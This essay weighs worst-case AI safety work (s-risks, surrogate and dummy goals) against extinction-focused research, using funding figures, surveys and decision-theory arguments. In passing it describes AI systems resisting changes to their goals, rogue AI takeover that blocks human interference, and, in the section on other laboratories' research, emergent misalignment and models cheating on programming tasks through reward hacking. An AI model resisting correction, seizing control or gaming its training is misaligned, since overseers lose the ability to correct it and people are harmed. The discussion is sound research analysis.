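We might not have to predict the distant future if something settles its course soon. An AI will normally resist changes to its goals, because it judges those changes by the goals it already has. If one AI became powerful enough to defeat its rivals and prevent human interference, its goals could shape the future for a very long time. We would then only have to predict how our actions affect that AI's goals. DiGiovanni gives this reply to cluelessness in the beginner's guide, but warns that it may still be hard to tell which lasting outcomes are most prone to vast suffering.

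DiGiovanni's 2025 essay is more pessimistic. It offers "wild guesses" about the effects of AI control research. In one example, the research makes a future under rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and a future under benevolent humans 1 point more likely, with most of the remaining point going to a mixture of other futures. The rogue AI's future is worth 0.7. The research raises the expected value of the future by 0.0058 if the benevolent humans' future is worth 2, but lowers it by 0.0122 if their future is worth only 0.2.

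Many people would reject the second estimate, because it makes a future under benevolent humans worse than one under rogue AI. They can then reach a firmer verdict in this example, but they still have to know whether the research makes rogue AI less likely. Kollin and colleagues cite Simon Friederich's warning that attempts to steer towards a good lasting outcome can backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens could help someone build a weapon.

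The argument that an AI's goals will persist is a better reply when engineers build the measure directly into the AI. A dummy goal affects what the AI does after a takeover through a few fairly clear steps, while a campaign to change AI companies' culture affects it through many. But an AI that protects its goals will also protect any mistake in the dummy goal.

### Setting aside what nobody can foresee

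Some people argue that we can ignore unknown effects because the good and bad ones cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that new discoveries upset this balance. If researchers found that a safeguard made developers careless, for example, they would have reason to expect other side effects they hadn't thought of. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the good and bad ones still balanced exactly.

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, a way to ignore unforeseeable effects without assuming that they cancel out. In one version, we set aside everyone for whom we can't tell which option is better, and decide on the basis of everyone else. In the version they prefer, we look for the largest groups of people for whom we can tell which option is better. The donor in Mogensen's example could then choose the malaria nets because they save children's lives now.

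Bracketing can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. The version that Kollin and colleagues reject can even favour an option that turns out worse whatever happens. They show that people who plan ahead in a suitable way can use bracketing without making a series of choices that leaves them worse off with nothing in return.

Even if bracketing works, it may weaken the case for worst-case AI safety. Kollin and colleagues think it favours helping people in the near future, because we usually know less about our effects on the distant future. If so, we might have to set aside the vast suffering that worst-case measures are supposed to prevent, leaving only their immediate drawbacks.

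Measures with near-term benefits would do better. Preventing malicious personas in language models could protect people who use them now, and interruptibility might save people alive today from an AI that tries to kill them. A dummy goal that matters only after everyone is dead has no near-term benefit.

### When to intervene

The Center on Long-Term Risk treats whether its own work helps or harms as an open question. In its 2025 review, it reports studying when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. The review also links to a memo with two tests for whether a measure is robust.

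The first test in DiGiovanni's memo *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* is whether the change we intend to make would be good overall. For instance, it is unclear whether replacing space colonisation by misaligned AI with colonisation by humans would be an improvement. The second test is whether our measure would make the intended change without other effects that outweigh it. AI safety work could fail this test by making AI companies complacent, or by increasing the risk of a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

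A dummy goal that leads an AI to create no minds passes the first test for a negative utilitarian, but may fail it for a classical utilitarian who thinks most of those minds would be happy. A coding mistake could make the goal fail the second test for both. Anyone who wants to show that a measure is acceptable to many value systems therefore has to repeat both tests for each one, since people also disagree about which side effects outweigh the benefit.

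The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* describe research on "strategic readiness", which includes working through scenarios of AI progress and modelling the effects of interventions to find out when to use them. For 2026, the Center planned to study the conditions under which it could safely put its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements into practice, and which real-world developments would show that it was time to do so. Much of this research is not public, so people with other values can't yet check whether those conditions protect what they care about.

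Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because by the time researchers know whether promoting surrogate goals is safe, an AI may already have made its demands, and it may then be too late for a surrogate goal to help.

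## Competition for researchers, money and attention

A researcher who spends a year on surrogate goals can't spend that year working to keep AI from killing everyone. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive might find surrogate goals harmless, or even slightly good, and still regret that a capable person is working on them. This opportunity cost doesn't count against Gloor's word "unobjectionable", which requires only harmlessness, but it may be the most common reason for people to withhold money and staff.

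### What a move has to achieve

Take a value system that rates flourishing at 1, extinction at 0 and vast suffering at −1. A researcher who works against extinction lowers its probability by x, and the cases she averts become flourishing, so her work is worth x. If she moves to worst-case safety, she lowers the probability of vast suffering by s instead. Each averted case is worth 2 if it becomes flourishing, because the value rises from −1 to 1, but only 1 if it becomes extinction. The move is worthwhile in the first case if

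2s ≥ x

and in the second if

s ≥ x

For instance, if she would have cut extinction risk by four in a million, she has to cut the risk of vast suffering by at least two in a million in the first case and four in a million in the second. Surrogate goals are closer to the first case, because a civilisation whose enemies aim their threats at something harmless can go on flourishing. Dummy goals that matter only after everyone has died belong to the second case.

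The table shows the required cut in the risk of vast suffering as a percentage of the cut in extinction risk she gives up.

| Value of vast suffering | Averted cases become flourishing | Averted cases become extinction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 91% | 1,000% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% |
| −10 | 9% | 10% |
| −100 | 1% | 1% |

Someone who thinks vast suffering is only a little worse than extinction would want a dummy goal to be ten times as effective as ordinary work against extinction. A strict negative utilitarian would accept one that was barely effective, because the researcher gives up nothing that this view values.

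In an online discussion of a talk on s-risks by Max Daniel, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, and that the known measures against them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those figures, someone would have to consider vast suffering about 1,000 times as bad as flourishing is good to prefer work on s-risks to work on existential risks. But he thought that studying s-risks to find better measures looked much more attractive than any measure then known, and probably deserved some resources even from people who weigh suffering and pleasure in a more ordinary way.

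### Five people in a field of 1,100

The Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors for $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. It wanted to hire one to three experimental researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, pay for computing, and keep a year's reserves. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025, one of the two successors left in August, and the center cut back on community work. A record number of people applied for its summer fellowship, but it took only four, partly to make sure each got good supervision.

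*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others in September 2025, up from 400 in total in 2022. It lists five people at the Center, or one in 220 of the field. These numbers are rough. Commenters pointed out that the count omits many university researchers and includes some people who spend much of their time on other subjects. The Center is also not the only relevant group, since the same list has eight people in the research group of Vincent Conitzer, who helped introduce safe Pareto improvements.

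The gap in money is wider. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, which averages more than the Center's entire appeal every hour.

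Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, although many of the figures are best guesses and some money is counted twice. The appeal comes to roughly one dollar in every 4,600 of that. Some of the rest goes to other worst-case work. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that plans to give up to $100 million across all its areas, supports research on cooperation between advanced AI systems. One of its founders, David Althaus, wrote the Center's report on s-risks with Gloor.

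Doubling the Center's staff would take five people, less than half a percent of the field's workforce. People who put survival first would lose little, even if all five came from work on preventing extinction.

An additional person may also achieve more in a small field. Suppose every doubling of a field's workforce removes the same share of the risk it works on. One more person is then a fifth of a doubling in a field of five but 1/1,100 of a doubling in a field of 1,100, which makes the newcomer 220 times as useful in the smaller field, other things being equal. Christiano's factor of 1,000 would shrink to about 4.5, and many people who give suffering only modest extra weight would approve of the move. This result is fragile because it assumes that his estimate didn't already allow for crowding, that the smaller field really has only five people, and that there is useful work ready for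 a sixth.

### Is talent or money scarcer?

In February 2026, people who lead AI safety organisations or influence the field met at a small conference. In memos for it, they broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money. In a survey of 59 of them, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14 areas that might deserve significantly more resources. One critic guessed that the kind of people invited represent about 30% of thinking on these risks, so the results may mostly reflect what one circle already believed.

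If talent is the constraint, a donation to worst-case safety takes little from other causes unless it pays for someone they could have hired. Such people are also in demand elsewhere. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a shift of concern towards extreme concentration of power. MacAskill replied with results from his own survey at the same conference, in which he asked 16 people where they would put a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked concentration of power first and misaligned AI second. The welfare and rights of AI systems came seventh of nine, and acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can reason about each other) came eighth. Worst-case safety wasn't on the list under its own name.

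MacAskill also estimated that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour as work on concentration of power. Neglect is therefore an argument for several small fields, not just worst-case safety, and these fields compete for many of the same people.

The shortage of talent varies by level of experience. Manifund describes a funding round in which 581 projects applied, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 shared $1 million. A fund for research on corrigibility, which should help against both extinction and vast suffering, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Plenty of people want to do this work, and some of them lack money. People who can supervise beginners and choose good problems are harder to find, as the Center's four fellowship places suggest.

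Money can produce more researchers, given time. Kairos, which runs programmes to bring people into AI safety, received $50 million in two-year funding from Coefficient Giving and plans to double its staff within six months. Much larger sums may follow. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of this wealth will go to AI safety. If much of it does, the field will have far more money long before it has many more experienced supervisors, and each supervisor's time will become more valuable.

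Public attention may be the hardest of the three to share. Hutchinson notes that the risk of concentrated power brings people together because many find it more plausible than extinction. Far fewer are likely to worry about simulated animals in another galaxy. A campaigner with half an hour of a minister's time has a good reason not to mention those animals, even if the campaigner cares about them.

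### Whether AI can do some of the work

AI systems that did safety research would ease the shortage of human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

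Improving a given score is a different skill from choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to the latter. Given 92 pairs of safety proposals, the best model matched the experts' preference on 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

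In worst-case safety, AI agents might soon do much of the work that researchers can measure, such as testing whether a model is spiteful in a bargaining game. But nobody can score what a dummy goal would make a superintelligent AI do over a million years. Unless that changes, automation would free people from the measurable problems and leave everyone competing for the few researchers with good judgement about the rest. Automated research would also compete for the computing power that the Center already needs for its experiments.

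### Asking alignment researchers to help

In 2023, Gloor proposed that work on s-risks would take fewer resources if alignment researchers did it. The first people to study s-risks, including Gloor himself, chose the subject because of their values rather than their skills. They began with the worst outcomes they could imagine and looked for ways to prevent them, whereas most researchers begin with a problem they have some idea how to solve. Gloor came to think that the most promising measures depend on how advanced AI systems work and how developers train them, which alignment researchers know much more about.

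He had in mind measures such as keeping an AI's design far from any that would produce a fate worse than death, training early systems not to reason about distant superintelligences, which might try to influence them, and not building powerful AIs that have little to lose. An AI that wants only paperclips, for example, considers an empty universe and a human utopia about equally worthless, so it has little reason to bargain cautiously. Even a researcher who expects alignment to fail can work on these measures, because they affect what kind of misaligned AI we get.

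One objection is that diverting alignment researchers to worst-case safety measures would sacrifice more valuable work than diverting anyone else. Gloor describes them as having a comparative advantage, but economists use that term for whoever gives up the least by doing a job, and the best person for the job may give up the most.

| Person | Alignment results per year | Worst-case results per year |
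|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 10 | 4 |
| S-risk specialist | 1 | 2 |

The alignment researcher is better at both jobs but gives up 2.5 alignment results for every worst-case result, while the specialist gives up only half of one. Someone who wants plenty of both kinds of result should leave the specialist on worst-case safety and the alignment researcher on alignment.

Gloor lists opportunity costs among the things researchers should consider, and he didn't ask most of them to change jobs. He wrote for those who already think about strategy and the long-term future, and mainly wanted them to watch for good opportunities. If all 600 technical researchers gave this 1% of their time, or two to three working days a year, the total would equal six full-time workers, which is more than the Center's listed staff. They might notice that a planned training method is likely to make a model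 vindictive, though they won't write a proof about bargaining in two days each. People who put survival first would lose at most 1% of their researchers' time, and probably less, because a vindictive model is a danger to them too.

### Research that other laboratories took up

Moving people to worst-case research takes nothing away from ordinary safety work if ordinary safety teams want that research anyway. The best example so far is work on malicious personas in language models, which the Center on Long-Term Risk pursued because it considers malice an especially worrying kind of failure for s-risks.

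The Center's researchers worked with others on the experiment that started it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw and no warning. On a selected set of questions about other topics, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. The wider misalignment didn't appear when the training examples contained equally insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

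This suggests that a model generalises from what its behaviour seems to imply about its character. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Inoculation Prompting*, which describes openly asking for unwanted behaviour during training. In a simple test, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Once they removed the instruction, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to make it a lasting habit.

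In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, working mainly at Anthropic, tried the technique on a more serious problem. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned in other ways too. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, even though the models still cheated more than 99% of the time.

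OpenAI and many others have also followed up the original finding. In its own follow-up work, the Center reports that examples of reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment, and that even training data with no misaligned behaviour can do so.

Someone who cares only about survival has no reason to regret this work, which used a handful of people and gave much larger teams a tool they wanted. It is harder to know how much the worst-case motive contributed, since another group might have found the same effect a few months later. Worst-case research is likely to spread this way only if it also improves ordinary products, because, as Baumann pointed out, companies have little commercial reason to pay for other precautions against s-risks.

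### Putting existential risk first

Some people think that reducing existential risk should come before everything else. Bostrom wrote that for a certain kind of utilitarian, it should be "priority number one, two, three and four". His maxipok rule applies the same priority more generally.

Taken literally, maxipok gives fail-safe research no value, because it counts only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. An empty universe and a universe of torment are both existential catastrophes, so replacing torment with emptiness doesn't change that chance. On this reading, any researcher who could reduce existential risk even slightly should do that instead of fail-safe research.

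Forethought argues against the Maxipok rule with an example about bioterrorism. In the example, the world's governments can form a strong world government, which would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If a good future is worth 1, its expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. The world government adds 0.01 by avoiding catastrophe and loses 0.05 by making the future afterwards worse. Someone following Maxipok would count only the gain and so choose the world government, even though its expected value is lower.

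This calculation treats every catastrophe as worth zero, so it also leaves out the benefit of fail-safe measures. Including that benefit requires a third part, the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the improvement in its average value. The median respondent in the February survey put the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 at 25%. If one in 100 such catastrophes involved vast suffering and was worth −1, and the others were worth 0, the average would be −0.01. Removing the suffering would add 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.0025.

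That is about a third of one percent of the future's expected value. Forethought proposes that altruists should pay attention to all "grand challenges", which it defines as events where our decisions change that value by at least a tenth of one percent. In this example, worst-case safety would qualify even for people who give suffering no extra weight. But the one-in-100 figure is a guess, and no known measure would remove the whole risk.

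Critics replied to Forethought that maxipok was only ever a rule of thumb, so one counterexample doesn't settle whether it gives better advice than the alternatives. One critic thought that most lasting changes for the worse would leave the future with less than 10% of its potential value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another argued that maxipok is easier for rivals to agree on, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but are unlikely to agree on which values should govern it forever.

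This last point helps worst-case safety more than it helps most of Forethought's grand challenges. Rival governments that can't agree on a good future may still agree that nobody should create one full of extreme suffering. A third critic doubted that many future lives would be worse than death, because people could choose to end them. That seems too optimistic about simulated animals, which may have no such choice. But the critic made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat and thought this was worth guarding against, so even someone who expects few miserable lives can see a use for surrogate goals.

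The best reason to keep extinction first is that the benefit of preventing it lasts. Hutchinson observes that the effects of most attempts to change the distant future fade within years or centuries, while preventing extinction may matter for as long as there are people. MacAskill answered that AI safety mostly isn't about extinction, because a misaligned AI would itself spread through space and he expected some humans to survive in most cases. He put the chance below 1% that something happens by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars. If he is right, the researcher in the first example is influencing what kind of civilisation fills the universe, whether she works to prevent an empty universe or a miserable one. That strengthens the case for checking how much that civilisation might suffer.

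### Sharing the work

Gloor proposes that people who care about the long-term future respond to this competition by supporting a portfolio of projects that reflects the range of their values. Each person would do the work they are best placed to do. The portfolio would include a large share of alignment research, but also enough targeted work against s-risks to make vast suffering less likely overall.

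He thought this should be possible because nobody knows whether alignment research raises or lowers s-risks, and its effect is probably smaller than that of the best targeted measures. If alignment research changes the chance of vast suffering by between −0.02 and +0.02 percentage points, and targeted work lowers it by 0.05, the package lowers it by at least 0.03. Suffering reducers can therefore accept the deal without first settling the argument about near misses.

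They might still prefer the targeted work without the alignment research. Gloor replies that companies will try to align their systems anyway, as the defender of safety work argued in the 2021 debate. This reply is less persuasive for research that companies wouldn't do themselves.

People on the other side need a reason to fund the safeguards. Gloor suggests that they may be unsure how much weight they would give to suffering if they thought about it longer. They might also follow the rule of helping others' values when doing so benefits those others greatly and requires little sacrifice. He compares those who want an enormous future population to parents who want many children. It isn't wrong for parents to have a large family, but they ought to take reasonable precautions so that none of the children ends up miserable.

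In the comments under Daniel's talk, Christiano proposed a more explicit bargain. Everybody would spend a little time on s-risks and do whatever was easy, and in return, suffering reducers would do less of what tends to lead to the world's destruction. Sotala immediately accepted and promised not to destroy the world. The trade is a little odd, because most suffering reducers already think they shouldn't make extinction more likely, and nobody should be rewarded for sticking to that.

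Christiano gave a better reason for people with ordinary values to work on s-risks. If only suffering reducers do this work, their surest way to get more of it done is to convert others to their views, and people who value happiness more would rather they didn't. These people can reduce the need for conversions by doing some of the work themselves. Gloor saw a similar conflict over timing. Suffering reducers have a reason to ask people to decide on their values now, while those more hopeful about the future would rather wait until humanity is safe and can think carefully. Shared work on s-risks reduces this conflict too.

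The definition of an s-risk is partly a product of such cooperation. The report that introduced the term originally defined it as suffering on an astronomical scale, such as more than has existed on Earth so far. That definition could include a galaxy-wide utopia where people sometimes get headaches. If 10^18 people each had a headache for one hour a year, their yearly hours of pain would be over ten times the hours all humans so far have spent alive. People complained because calling this an s-risk made it sound as if someone wanted to prevent the utopia.

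Gloor and his former colleagues at the Center therefore added a requirement that the suffering be significant relative to how much we should expect. They wanted the term to cover only things that could be a practical priority for someone, and to stop alarming people who hope for a large and happy future. The change makes misunderstandings less likely, but it can't remove disagreements about values. Anyone who prefers an empty galaxy to one with minor suffering will still prefer it under the new definition. Gloor also admits that the definition isn't rigorous, because people differ widely over how much suffering to expect.

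### People outside the bargain

Gloor's portfolio reflects the values of longtermists, who think that influencing the distant future is among the most important things we can do. Most people aren't longtermists. Charities that work on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share of the Anthropic money, and the philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that it was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to do something about extreme poverty. Someone who shares that priority gains nothing from a compromise between two kinds of longtermist. They may have no objection to surrogate goals but still think that every dollar spent on them should go to hungry children instead.

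Others are missing from the bargain because nobody wants to deal with them. People who would build a hell for the wicked lose if a portfolio includes rules against extreme punishment, and no one has offered them anything in exchange. The digital minds that worst-case research aims to protect can't take part because they don't exist yet. Suffering reducers bargain for them without knowing what they would want, and some of these minds might prefer a risky existence to none.

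How much these absences matter depends on whose resources are used. Donors can spend their own money on worst-case safety without asking people who would rather spend it on malaria nets. A government that paid for the same research with taxes, or required AI companies to do it, would owe a justification to many people who had no part in the agreement.
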